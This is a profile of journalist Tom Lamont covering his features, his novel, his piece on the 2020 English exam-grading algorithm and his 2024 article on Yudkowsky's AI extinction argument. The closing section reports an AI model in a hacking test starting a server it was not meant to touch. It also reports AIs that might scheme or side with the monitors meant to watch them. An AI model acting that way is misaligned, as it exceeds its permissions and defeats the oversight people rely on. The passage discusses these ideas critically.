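# Tom Lamont: features writer and his reporting on technology and AI risk

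## Lamont's career and the kinds of stories he writes

Tom Lamont is a London journalist and novelist who writes long reported articles and interviews, chiefly for the Guardian, the Observer and the American edition of GQ. He wrote about pubs, oil rigs and pop stars for years before he took up technology, which is only one of his subjects. His technology stories include one on information overload, one on the algorithm that set English pupils' exam grades in 2020, and one, in February 2024, on the "neo-luddites" and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. This report relies on published editors' notes, summaries and listings for its descriptions of his Guardian and GQ articles.

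### From the Observer to GQ

The Irish Times' *Going Home by Tom Lamont* introduces him as a freelance features writer with the Guardian and the Observer, which was for decades the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. He was interviewing musicians early on. According to Penguin Random House's *Tom Lamont*, he has written about Adele and Harry Styles since they became famous in the 2010s. (Adele's first album came out in 2008, so the decade fits Styles better.)

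According to Hachette's *Tom Lamont*, his British publisher's biography, he became one of the founding writers of the Guardian's Long Read desk in 2015. The Long Read, the paper's section for magazine-length stories, is a little older than that. On 12 September 2014, Poynter (2014), an American journalism institute, reported that the Guardian would start a new print section the following week, with long reads edited by Jonathan Shainin, formerly of the New Yorker. When The Guardian's *Special Edition*, a podcast episode, reunited the launch team ten years later, the people in the studio were the editors Shainin, David Wolf and Clare Longrigg.

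The publisher's date could still be right for Lamont himself. His earliest Guardian story on Longform, a directory of long articles, dates from October 2015, about thirteen months after the launch. The directory is selective, so he may well have written for the section sooner. "Founding writer" probably means he was among the regulars who established the section in its first year or so.

Lamont began writing for American GQ in 2017. He has also written for 1843, the Economist's magazine, and for the monthly Prospect. Prospect's *Tom Lamont* lists two pieces, one about Prince Harry's fight with the press and one about Eliot Higgins, the founder of the online investigations group Bellingcat. Money may be part of the reason he writes for several publications. In Nieman Storyboard's *A longform editor on immersive storytelling and its role in journalism*, an interviewer asked Wolf, who now edits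 the Long Read, whether a freelance could live on this kind of work alone. "How big is your family trust fund?" he replied. Most people who write long features need a second job.

### What a long-form feature is

A long-form feature is a reported, magazine-style article of several thousand words, built on scenes and interviews. In 2016, the printed Guardian ran the Long Read between the international news and the opinion-led pages (Eye, 2016). The form itself also falls somewhere between news and opinion.

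When an oil rig runs aground in a storm, a news correspondent reports that day where it is, whether it is leaking and what the owner says. A few days later, a columnist uses it to argue that the industry needs stricter rules. A long-form writer asks where the rig was going and why, finds the people who saw it come ashore, and publishes months afterwards. A technology correspondent works like the news correspondent, but on a permanent beat, covering the same companies and regulators every week for readers who already follow them. Wolf told Nieman Storyboard that a short piece has to take some knowledge for granted, whereas the Long Read is written for an intelligent reader "who knows nothing about the subject" and supplies everything that reader needs.

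Wolf described the working routine in an earlier interview, Nieman Storyboard's *At the Guardian's Long Read, no rigid formula or geographic limits*. A writer pitches an idea, discusses it with an editor, and sometimes sketches a plan before getting approval. Pieces then take at least a month and usually two to four, so the editors rarely care about a news hook. They want "big stories that unfold over time, rather than a report from a place", since the rest of the paper already carries news and short features. Pieces usually ran to 4,000 to 6,000 words at the time, but some of Lamont's are much longer. Longform lists two of his Guardian stories as 45-minute reads, or at least 9,000 words each at an ordinary pace.

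All this is expensive, and it can fail. Wolf conceded that a good reporter may spend a long time on a good idea and come back with something that should run at 1,000 words, or not at all. There are also drawbacks for readers, which Wolf did not mention. A correspondent builds up knowledge of a field and contacts who will say when a claim is nonsense. A features writer new to the field relies much more on whoever agrees to talk, and a fast-moving subject may have changed by the time the piece appears. Wolf sees being new to a subject as an advantage. After a couple of pieces with a writer, he likes to assign that person something unfamiliar, because he thinks someone who is good on music will be good on other things.

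### A pub and a drilling platform

Lamont's career fits that theory rather well. His first big Long Read on record, *The Death and Life of the Great British Pub* (2015), listed by Longform, is about the Golden Lion, a backstreet pub in Camden, north London. The landlord, Dave Murphy, nearly had the pub "bought mysteriously from underneath him" but fought off the developers in 2015 after exhausting months, according to Time Out's *The Golden Lion*. The Campaign for Real Ale's listing, *Golden Lion*, dates the rescue to 2013 and describes a long campaign against turning the building into flats, which ended when the sitting tenant bought it. The two dates quite possibly mark the beginning and end of the same fight.

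Lamont used one pub's planning dispute, ordinarily a local news story, to write about the decline of pubs across the country. Wolf, listing favourites for Nieman Storyboard, chose a story about a pub resisting developers, almost certainly this one, because it "contained the history and philosophy of the British pub". Throughout his work, Lamont follows one small case closely and uses it to explore a larger subject.

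Lamont's May 2017 article "Where Oil Rigs Go to Die" follows a single rig, the 17,000-tonne Transocean Winner, which was on its way to the scrapyard when a storm drove it onto the rocks of the Isle of Lewis, off the west coast of Scotland. According to getAbstract's *Summary of Where Oil Rigs Go to Die*, Lamont followed the rig from the North Sea through an expensive salvage to its end in Turkey. The summary also explains why rigs were being scrapped. Oil prices had collapsed, there were too many rigs, and owners decommissioned more than 40 of them in 2015 alone. An idle rig costs money to anchor and maintain, while scrapping it brings in at least some money. The article's appeal went beyond the oil industry, but Schnitger Corp's *Read this* (2017), a note from an industry analyst, also recommended it to clients as "thrilling reading".

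The Transocean Winner ran aground in August 2016, and Lamont's story about the rig appeared at the start of the following May. If the grounding drew him to the story, he had at most nine months to follow the rig. In that case, he must have pieced together the storm from other people's accounts. Following an object takes a reporter through every stage of a business that few people inside it ever see whole, but it is a poor guide to what is normal. The Transocean Winner made the news because its tow went wrong, and its story doesn't show how the other forty-odd rigs fared.

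### Grenfell, Salisbury and Hampstead Heath

Lamont's GQ stories have a different tone. On 14 June 2017 a fire destroyed Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. According to Longreads' *This Frenzied, Dirty, Impossible Evacuation* (2017), Lamont "spent months reporting" with residents, bereaved relatives, firefighters and their families, and the workers who dealt with the aftermath. GQ published his story in November, about five months after the fire. It is about the choices people made on the stairs. Firefighters on their way up met residents in trouble and had to decide whether to stop for them or push past and try to reach people on higher floors. They did both, hundreds of times, and had to live with those decisions afterwards.

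Interviews on this scale are about the only way to learn this. A reporter with enough witnesses can compare their memories of the same landing and find out what a firefighter knew when making a decision, which a death toll can't show. But the witnesses were recalling smoke and darkness months later, and those who died could not correct them. Interviews also couldn't establish who was responsible for the building's flammable cladding. That took a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, which delivered its final report only in September 2024.

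GQ also published Lamont's *Inside the Poisoning of a Russian Double Agent* in August 2018, nine months after his Grenfell story. It covers Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and who collapsed in Salisbury that March after someone poisoned him with a nerve agent. The investigation was still under way when the story appeared. Of the stories listed here, it is the most like a security correspondent's work.

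In March 2020, Lamont returned to writing about a single person. Dominic Van Allen, 46, was a handyman who had worked as a stagehand until a bone disease made him stop. He spent his evenings drinking at a pub beside Hampstead Heath, a large park in one of London's most expensive districts, then went home to a bunker under the park. According to Newser's *Homeless Man Lived Secret Life Underground*, he and a friend began digging in 2013, in scrub thick enough to hide the work from the main footpath. They made a room 10 feet by 14, shored it up with wood and improvised concrete, and fitted a concealed hatch. The bunker was illegal, but Van Allen was full of praise for its location, which had a station, a hospital and three bus routes.

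Wolf told Nieman Storyboard that the subject of a profile of an unknown person must "illuminate a world" as well as have an extraordinary life. Van Allen meets that test because of why he lived in the hole. He earned a little from odd jobs and had no addiction or mental illness, but he could not come close to affording London rents. Longreads' *The Man Who Lived in a Hole in Hampstead Heath* (2020) recounts that he never got to the top of any housing list because so many Londoners were worse off. This would be hard to show with homelessness statistics, since a man with a phone, a passport and a regular pub does not look homeless to anybody counting. The difficulty of counting such people also limits what Lamont could establish. Van Allen was sure there were many others like him, and he may have been right, but his own case is not evidence of how many.

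When the Long Read turned ten, its editors chose the story as a favourite from 2020. Lamont recorded a new introduction for the podcast version that November (Lamont, 2024, *10 years of the long read*).

### Interviews with the famous

Penguin Random House calls Lamont "the interviewer of choice" for Adele and Harry Styles. This is a publisher's promotional description, but he has written in depth about both since their early fame. He has also interviewed the actor Jeff Bridges.

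Interviewing celebrities, like interviewing Grenfell survivors, depends on getting someone to give up time. Wolf told Nieman Storyboard that he drops a proposed profile if the subject seems unwilling to offer more than a coffee, because the writer will never get enough to work with. He makes an exception for politicians and powerful businessmen. The rule makes for richer profiles, but it also favours subjects who want to be profiled. Pop stars can put pressure on a writer because a singer who can pick the interviewer can also pick a different one next time. This doesn't establish whether such pressure has softened anything Lamont wrote about Adele or Styles, and neither does the publisher's compliment.

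### The novels

Sceptre published Lamont's first novel, *Going Home*, in Britain in 2024, and Knopf published it in the United States in 2025. In the novel, Téo Erskine, aged 30, goes back to the north London suburb of Enfield to see his ailing father, Vic, and ends up looking after Joel, a friend's two-year-old son. The narration moves between Téo, Vic, Téo's unreliable friend Ben and Sibyl, the new rabbi.

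Lamont began serious work on his debut novel in the autumn of 2021, according to Jewish News' *Tradition, parenting and 'Jewishness' are at the core of Tom Lamont's debut*. He approached the characters much as he would the subjects of his newspaper profiles, with a duty of care towards them, and drew on notes he had taken while raising his own son. In a 2025 interview with Diane Slocum, *Going Home Can Be More Than You Bargained For*, he said he needed a carer dependable enough to make the plot plausible. He worried that such a man might be "a bit of a drag" if left to carry the whole book, so he gave chapters to other characters, above all Ben. Sibyl started as a minor figure, but her part grew because Lamont saw a use for her as "a confessional figure". Like an interviewer, she is someone to whom both the wild friend and the cautious one might believably open up.

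Reviewers mostly liked the book, and several praised the characters. Jonathan McAloon of the Financial Times, in a review that Penguin Random House reprints, called Lamont a "champion and poetic transcriber of the local", a description that also fits the pub story. The Irish Times reviewer admired the dialogue and complained of enormous plot holes, but was in tears by the end. The Authors' Club longlisted the novel for its 2025 Best First Novel Award. Hachette and his other publishers also call him an "award-winning journalist", but don't name the award.

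By the time Lamont spoke to Slocum, he had something like a draft of a second novel and was showing it to people. He told her the writing had not got any easier. Hachette has announced the novel for 2027 under the title *In Touch*.

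## Two earlier stories about technology: information overload and the exam algorithm

Lamont wrote about technology as he had written about pubs and oil rigs, using one case to explore a large subject. In 2020 he wrote for 1843 about an artist who had shut himself in the dark, and in 2021 he wrote for the Guardian about a teenager whose exam grades came from a formula. The exam story is easier to check because Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, published hundreds of pages on how the formula worked.

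### The artist in the dark

In December 2016 the British artist Sam Winston covered the windows of his London studio with blackout cloth and stayed inside, drawing in pencil on paper he could not see. He evidently found the darkness useful, because he later invited poets to spend time in it and write about it. Lamont opens "Can We Escape from Information Overload?" with this experiment. Information overload means receiving more information than a person or system can process, and a blackout is a crude way to reduce it.

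Winston was less unusual than he sounds. In the extract reprinted in The Living Library's *Can we escape from information overload?*, Lamont describes flotation-tank centres opening all over London before the pandemic, and Czech spas that sell clients a week in a dark suite. He writes that Bertram Gross, an American social scientist, coined the term "information overload" in the mid-1960s, and that Alvin Toffler, a professional futurist, popularised it in 1970 among some bleak predictions about human dependence on technology. A 1977 study said overload happens "when the amount of input to a system exceeds its processing capacity", a definition that covers machines as well as people.

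Most of the research Lamont cites doesn't show that. He mentions a 2011 study which found that Americans took in five times as much information a day as they had 25 years earlier, but this doesn't measure how much they could handle. He also cites a 2019 study by academics in Germany, Ireland and Denmark, almost certainly Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, as evidence that attention spans are shrinking. They measured how fast whole populations moved from one topic to the next, for instance how long a hashtag stayed popular on Twitter. Topics can change faster without anybody's concentration getting worse. The estimate that overload costs the American economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year comes from the Information Overload Research Group, which had some reason to find a large problem. Its co-founder Nathan Zeldes, whom Intel had once asked to reduce its workers' email, had more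 or less given up by the end of 2019. He thought the harm was probably irreversible and advised people to take up a hobby.

The article is better on interruption. One Friday Lamont's phone whistled with a tweet from a stranger in San Francisco, complaining that the men she tried to date were always away on retreats. He found it mildly stressful to read and couldn't work out why, but eventually decided that every tweet is a bit stressful. Hilda Burke, a psychotherapist who has written about smartphone addiction, told him that each trivial alert is "like a sheep dressed in wolf's clothing". The body gets ready to run or fight even though there is no threat.

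On this account, false alarms cause distraction more than the volume of messages does, and a single message is enough. The evidence is one therapist's opinion and one writer's introspection, but the account explains, as the statistics about quantity don't, why a person with very little to read can feel harassed by a phone.

### Bad filters and an old complaint

Clay Shirky, an American who writes about the internet, said, "There's no such thing as information overload. There's only filter failure," a remark quoted in Edge's *Information Overload*. *Information Overload* argues that there is always too much to attend to, so people need something to choose for them: an editor, a ranking of what other people have chosen, or a system that learns their interests. A large library holds far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet few people find it stressful, because the books stay on the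 shelves until somebody asks for them.

Shirky's reply fits Lamont's tweet awkwardly. About 4,000 people had endorsed the tweet, and a filter showed it to strangers because it was popular. The filter failed Lamont, but it may have worked well for Twitter, which wanted him to look at his phone. Whether a filter has failed depends on whom it is supposed to serve, and the neo-luddites would later ask whom technology in general is supposed to serve.

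Historians have a different objection, that people have been saying this since the invention of printing. Wood, in *Information overload, a history*, quotes the Harvard historian Ann Blair on the scholars of about 1500, who complained that printers rushed out books for profit and that the sheer number of books distracted readers from the ancient authors. Erasmus thought there were so many that even the useful ones lost their value. Standage (2018), in *Information overload is nothing new*, which also appeared in the magazine *1843*, describes overload as a feeling people have after the flow of information suddenly increases and before they develop tools to cope with it. For print, those tools included book reviews and indexes, which took several centuries to develop.

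The long history is a good reason to doubt Zeldes when he calls the harm irreversible. It is less comforting to people alive now, because remedies such as the index took several centuries to arrive. Smartphones also make sounds to get their owners' attention, which Erasmus's books did not. If Burke is right about false alarms, these alerts have added a problem that the printing press never caused.

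### A pupil Lamont already knew

Josiah Elleston-Burrell wanted to study architecture at University College London (UCL). Getting in depended on his A levels, the exams that English pupils take at about 18, usually in three subjects. Universities make most of their offers conditional on A-level grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail.

Lamont met Elleston-Burrell several times in 2019, usually before his shifts at a Waitrose supermarket. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Elleston-Burrell gets off the Croydon train and admits that he daydreams about changing platforms and carrying on to UCL, with a backpack and a student ID on a lanyard. The scene is valuable because Lamont recorded it before the pandemic, when neither of them could have known that an algorithm would be involved. Reporters who looked for disappointed pupils in August 2020 could hear about their hopes only in retrospect.

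The early meetings also make Elleston-Burrell a slightly fairer case than most, since Lamont did not pick him out because the algorithm had hurt him. (Whether the Guardian would have run thousands of words about a boy who simply got his grades is another matter.)

### How Ofqual calculated the grades

In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer's exams. He asked Ofqual for calculated grades that would be broadly in line with those of previous years. That ruled out using teachers' predictions without adjustment. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the predictions would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

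The method went roughly like this for each subject in each school:

1. Teachers predicted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils from best to worst, without ties. Ofqual asked for the ranking because people are better at judging who is stronger than at judging exactly how strong someone is.
2. Ofqual took the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years and worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade or better.
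3. It adjusted those shares for earlier attainment, using GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. National data showed how pupils with given GCSE results usually did at A level. Ofqual used this pattern to predict results for the 2020 pupils and for their predecessors, and added the difference to the school's record.
4. It went down the teachers' ranking and gave out grades from the top, so that the class matched the predicted shares as closely as whole pupils allow.
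5. It then set grade boundaries nationally, which could move pupils close to a boundary up or down.

The third step comes down to one line of arithmetic. For each grade, the predicted share of pupils at that grade or better is

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the school's past share, q is the national pattern's prediction for the 2020 pupils, and p is its prediction for the earlier ones. The factor r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE records Ofqual could match, taking whichever is lower, the current class or the past ones. With no matched records r is zero, and the school's past results are the whole prediction.

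That formula doesn't include the teachers' predicted grades. Timandra Harkness (2020) pointed out in UnHerd that for many pupils the calculation used only their rank, not their predicted grades.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because past results are a poor guide to a handful of pupils. It measured class size as the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number, of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the previous years. If the result was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended them with the formula, and above 15 it used the formula alone. A school that entered ten pupils every year would get exactly 15, so where entries were steady, the exception covered only classes of ten or fewer.

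### An invented class

Suppose twenty pupils at a school are taking A-level history. Sixty pupils took it there over the previous three years, and none got an A. The new class did a little better at GCSE than the earlier classes. Ofqual has everybody's GCSE records, so r is 1 and the adjustment applies in full.

| Grade or better | Past results | Adjustment | Prediction | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
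| A* | 0% | +0.5 | 0.5% | 0.1, rounded to 0 |
| A | 0% | +2 | 2% | 0.4, rounded to 0 |
| B | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 |
| C | 50% | +5 | 55% | 11 |
| D | 85% | +5 | 90% | 18 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The class gets three Bs, eight Cs, seven Ds and two Es. Maya, also invented, is the best historian the school has had in years. Her teacher predicts an A* and ranks her first, but she gets a B because that is the highest grade available to the class. Her very good GCSE results counted, but only as one-twentieth of the class's. If her teacher had predicted a C and still ranked her first, she would have got the same B. She is near the top of the B range, so the national boundaries in the last step might raise her grade, but only if they move in her favour.

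Now suppose Maya takes Latin instead, at a school that enters three pupils every year. Ofqual's measure of size is 4.5, below the threshold, so she keeps her A*.

### Results day and the reversal

Schools gave out the A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had predicted: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. About 2% were higher. Ofqual correctly emphasised that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the prediction, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. Lamont wrote of bright pupils at historically weak schools suffering "cliff-edge drops of two or three grades". About 25,000 grades, 3.5% of the total, were lower than predicted by two or more.

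In *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020), published three days before the results, Ofqual had objected to the word "downgraded" because teachers' judgements were only one part of the process. It had a point, because overall results rose. The share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. But a pupil in Maya's position would hardly have felt better for learning that her teacher's prediction was never the starting point.

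Scotland had gone back to teachers' grades on 11 August, and Wales did so shortly before England, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. By then teenagers had demonstrated in Westminster against the algorithm. On 17 August Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised and announced that pupils would receive the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). Williamson (2020) conceded that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably put right.

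Elleston-Burrell was at work when he heard. Lamont reached him that day and found him glum. "I don't even know, man," he kept saying. His reaction makes sense, because universities had filled places in the meantime. According to Paul Taylor in the London Review of Books (2020), 15,000 pupils now qualified for universities that no longer had room for them. By 19 August, UCL's admissions department alone had received more than 8,000 inquiries from anxious pupils and parents.

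### Did the algorithm reveal bias, or amplify it?

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", as City A.M.'s *The mutant algorithm* (2020) recounts. Lamont disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Student and the Algorithm* that algorithms don't go on mutant rampages and "only sometimes reveal and amplify the cruddy human biases that underpin them". He is plainly right that the algorithm didn't mutate, since it did what Ofqual had designed it to do. But amplifying a bias is different from revealing it, and the evidence for amplification is much more mixed.

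An older case shows how an algorithm can reveal a bias. Paul Taylor describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London introduced in 1979 to screen applicants. It agreed with the human selection panel 90 to 95 per cent of the time, partly because it copied the panel's prejudices and marked down candidates with names that did not sound European. The panel's members could have denied doing this, but the penalty was written into the program. Ofqual's formula exposed something similar about schools. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that past grades were a major input in all four UK nations, and that these grades contained known differences in attainment between groups.

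Amplification would have widened those differences, but according to the same review, all four regulators checked and found that the gaps between groups of pupils did not grow. Pupils from poorer backgrounds did lose more relative to their teachers' predictions. This is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks because, as Harkness notes, teachers of more deprived pupils have tended to over-predict in ordinary years too, so their pupils usually fall further below their predictions on results day.

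*Don't blame an algorithm* (Luckin, 2020) reports that the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 at state comprehensives. Private schools have more small classes, and Ofqual let small classes keep their teachers' optimistic grades because it didn't trust its formula with small numbers. So the method did favour pupils who were already advantaged, but Lamont's phrase doesn't quite describe how. The advantage came from a statistical precaution and didn't require any prejudice against state schools.

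"Amplify" fits best for individuals like Maya. A weak school makes an A* less likely in an ordinary year, perhaps through poorer teaching or lower expectations, but in 2020 the school's record could make one almost impossible. Comparing group averages won't show this, because someone else's lucky grades can offset the ones Maya lost.

### The officials or the system

Rose Luckin, a professor at UCL who works on AI in education, puts the responsibility on the people who chose the data and the method, above all those in charge at Ofqual. Paul Taylor points to the minister's instruction to keep results in line with earlier years. Either way, people could have decided differently. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts in March, but Ofqual wanted them to sign an agreement that would have barred them from commenting publicly on the model for five years. One of them, Guy Nason,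 told Harkness that Ofqual had treated the teachers' rankings as if they were certain.

The accuracy test was also weak. No teachers' rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual ranked that year's pupils by their actual exam marks and then checked how well the formula predicted their grades. Harkness compares this to predicting a horse race when the finishing order is already known. Even so, the formula got the exact grade right only 68 per cent of the time in its best A-level subject and 27 per cent in its worst. Sherwood (2020), in *CAGs rule OK*, calls the affair a failure of decision-making rather than statistics. He would have used a simple model to check whether each school's predictions were plausible, and otherwise left the teachers' grades alone.

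Other critics think the system was already unfair before the formula. Tiffany's *Algorithmic grading is not an answer to the challenges of the pandemic*, written just before England's results, argues that schools label children as high or low ability from infancy, and that education systems exist partly to rank them. Tiffany wonders whether exams should survive at all. Lamont leans towards this view. He thought Ofqual's mistake was to assume that the public would tolerate watching "our usual tricks for filtering and limiting young lives". Sherwood is angry at the officials, but his estimate that about one in four ordinary exam grades is wrong gives this view some support.

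Exam boards do use the usual tricks every year. They rely on statistical predictions to set grade boundaries, so the national share of As changes very little however hard everyone works. But in an ordinary year the limit is national, so Maya would compete with everyone in the country who sat the paper, and her own answers would count. In 2020 Ofqual set the limit school by school, and Maya had no exam to sit. Lamont's explanation leaves out this difference and lets the officials off too lightly. Tiffany's complaint is stronger about what happened next. Ofqual could replace Maya's B with an A* in four days, but it couldn't create another place on an architecture course, and UCL would have had to turn somebody away under any method of grading.

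## The 2024 article on Yudkowsky and the neo-luddites

Lamont usually follows one case, as he did with the pupil in the exam story, but for the article that the Guardian published on 17 February 2024, he gathered the views of at least half a dozen people who distrust AI. Most were writers, artists and podcasters who worried about jobs and about who controls new technology, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought everyone was going to die, probably quite soon.

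### The people in the article

Nick Hilton, host of the podcast *The Ned Ludd Radio Hour*, told Lamont, "I feel things fraying." Slashdot's *'Luddite' Tech-Skeptics See Bad AI Outcomes for Labor*, which reprinted parts of the article, describes him as one of the more optimistic interviewees. Molly Crabapple, a New York artist, described a luddite as someone who looks at technology critically and rejects whatever is "meant to disempower, deskill or impoverish them". Riley Quinn of the podcast *TrashFuture* warned that people who call technology agile and efficient usually mean that they have found a way around labour rules. The Digital Speaker's *When AI Dreams Turn to Nightmares*, a short summary by a professional futurist, also mentions Edward Ongweso Jr., who wants technology to be fair to the people it affects.

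Yudkowsky was then 44 and the lead researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He said that, if forced to give probabilities, the time left until machines end everything "looks more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two years or ten. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) also quotes him as seeing "a shred of a chance that humanity survives" and notes that he wanted AI development to stop immediately. HOLO's title is much firmer than what he said, since it leaves out the range and his reluctance to give probabilities.

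Some of Lamont's own wording is loose too. He called Yudkowsky a founding figure in the development of AI, and a Slashdot reader rudely objected that Yudkowsky had contributed nothing but noise. Both descriptions are exaggerated. According to Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Yudkowsky set up his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He soon came to think this was dangerous and went on to found the field of AI safety, while other people built the AI systems.

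Lamont also wrote that "rebellious self-aware machines" would do the killing, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AIs to rebel or be self-aware. In a TIME essay of 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious.

### Why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die

The essay was a response to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky thought a pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. His argument goes like this:

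1. Companies are on course to build AI that is smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous threshold lies, so a laboratory could cross it without noticing.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, or can read what is going on inside it.
3. A system that doesn't care about people will use the world for its own purposes. People are made of atoms, and it could use those for something else.
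4. People would lose the fight. Yudkowsky compares it to the 11th century fighting the 21st. The AI wouldn't need a body at first, because some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email.
5. There is no second attempt. Making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, and engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

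In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains the second and third steps. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a new AI model starts as billions of random numbers. An automatic process feeds it examples and adjusts each number slightly, depending on whether that number made the right answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the model gives good answers, but nobody designed how it arrives at them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI as a gardener grows a plant.

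They then argue that growing a mind is a poor way to choose what it wants. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. That worked until people could make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for answers people approve of might leave it with some drive that happened to produce approval during training. With more power, the AI might satisfy that drive by drugging people until they expressed happiness, or by doing something unrelated to people.

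An AI can "want" something in this sense without feeling anything. A chess engine acts as if it wants to win because training rewarded moves that led to winning. In one hacking test, OpenAI's model o1 found that the programmers had forgotten to start a server it needed. It found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task, which nobody had trained it to do. The authors expect stronger systems to be at least as persistent, and to treat people roughly as people treat orangutans, which hardly anyone hates but whose land people want.

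Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is easy to predict but its details, including the date, are hard, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. Their book spends little time on the date. So the line HOLO picked out from Lamont's article, about five years and 50, concerns the part of Yudkowsky's view that his argument depends on least.

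### What the essay says about airstrikes

In TIME, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would close the big computer farms, limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and track every sale of GPUs, the chips used for training. If a country outside the agreement started building such a farm, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

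This isn't a call for nuclear strikes, though some people took it as one. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky explained that the strike would use conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. If Russia built a giant computer farm and threatened to answer any attack with nuclear weapons, he thinks the allies should bomb the farm anyway, and should tell Russia so well in advance so that it doesn't expect them to back down. He still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and he asks only for lawful force to back a treaty, not for violence by private individuals. Lamont's joke that this kind of thinking ends with "our fingers … fumbling for the nuclear codes" comes close to the common misreading.

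The correct reading is still alarming. Yudkowsky concedes that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary. His precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so Osirak says little about the hardest case. If extinction is nearly certain without a ban, then some risk of nuclear war is a price worth paying. If the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, the trade looks much worse. The proposal therefore depends on how confident anyone can be in his argument. (He didn't expect governments to adopt it in any case.)

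### Objections and replies

Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, makes the most damaging objection. The claim that humanity gets only one attempt assumes that engineers can learn very little about dangerous AIs from today's systems. This would be true if AI jumped suddenly from below human ability to far above it, known as a fast takeoff. If AI improves gradually, engineers can practise on systems only slightly weaker than the next ones and correct their mistakes as they go. Collier complains that the book covers the idea of a fast takeoff in two sentences and never defends it.

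Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the book's online supplement explains this further, arguing that an AI that engineers can test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everybody, just as a spacecraft on a test bench is in a different situation from one near Mars.

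This is partly right. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could win, and nobody can rehearse that moment. But NASA's Viking 1, tested only on Earth, landed on Mars in 1976 on the agency's first attempt. Without the sudden jump, the argument still supports a serious risk of extinction, but not the near-certainty Yudkowsky expressed when he told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

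Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help solve the problem. Weaker systems might do years of safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Their second point is stronger. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line even if they could never have found it, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an AI will stay friendly once it no longer has to. Yudkowsky and Soares say less about the large amount of useful research that falls short of a complete solution.

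Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a different complaint, that the book builds its conclusion into the meaning of "intelligence". If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at plotting and inventing weapons, it will beat them by definition too. But the authors argue that an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius would be enough, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than a person and work around the clock. Kraus answers that intelligence still isn't power. Laboratories could guard their models better, and cheaper AIs could watch the expensive ones for signs of scheming. The authors expect those AIs to side with each other, since nobody knows how to steer any of them reliably. Whether they would is an open question that definitions can't settle.

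Collier also points out that Yudkowsky has kept the same conclusion despite a complete change in the technology. In 2006 he assumed programmers would write AIs by hand and concluded that these would end up with alien values. Companies now grow AIs, and the book treats this as a reason to expect alien values. He could say that the danger never depended on the method, but then the method is weaker evidence than the book suggests. Some present evidence also counts against his conclusion. Companies train current models on human writing, and when chatbots go wrong, it is often in familiar ways, such as flattery.

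### What the luddites fought, and what their successors want

The neo-luddites take their name and most of their argument from English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. Brian Merchant, the movement's best-known advocate, started reading about these workers because people called him a luddite whenever he criticised a technology company. In *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (Current Affairs, 2024), published a month before Lamont's article, he argues that people who use the word as an insult get the history wrong.

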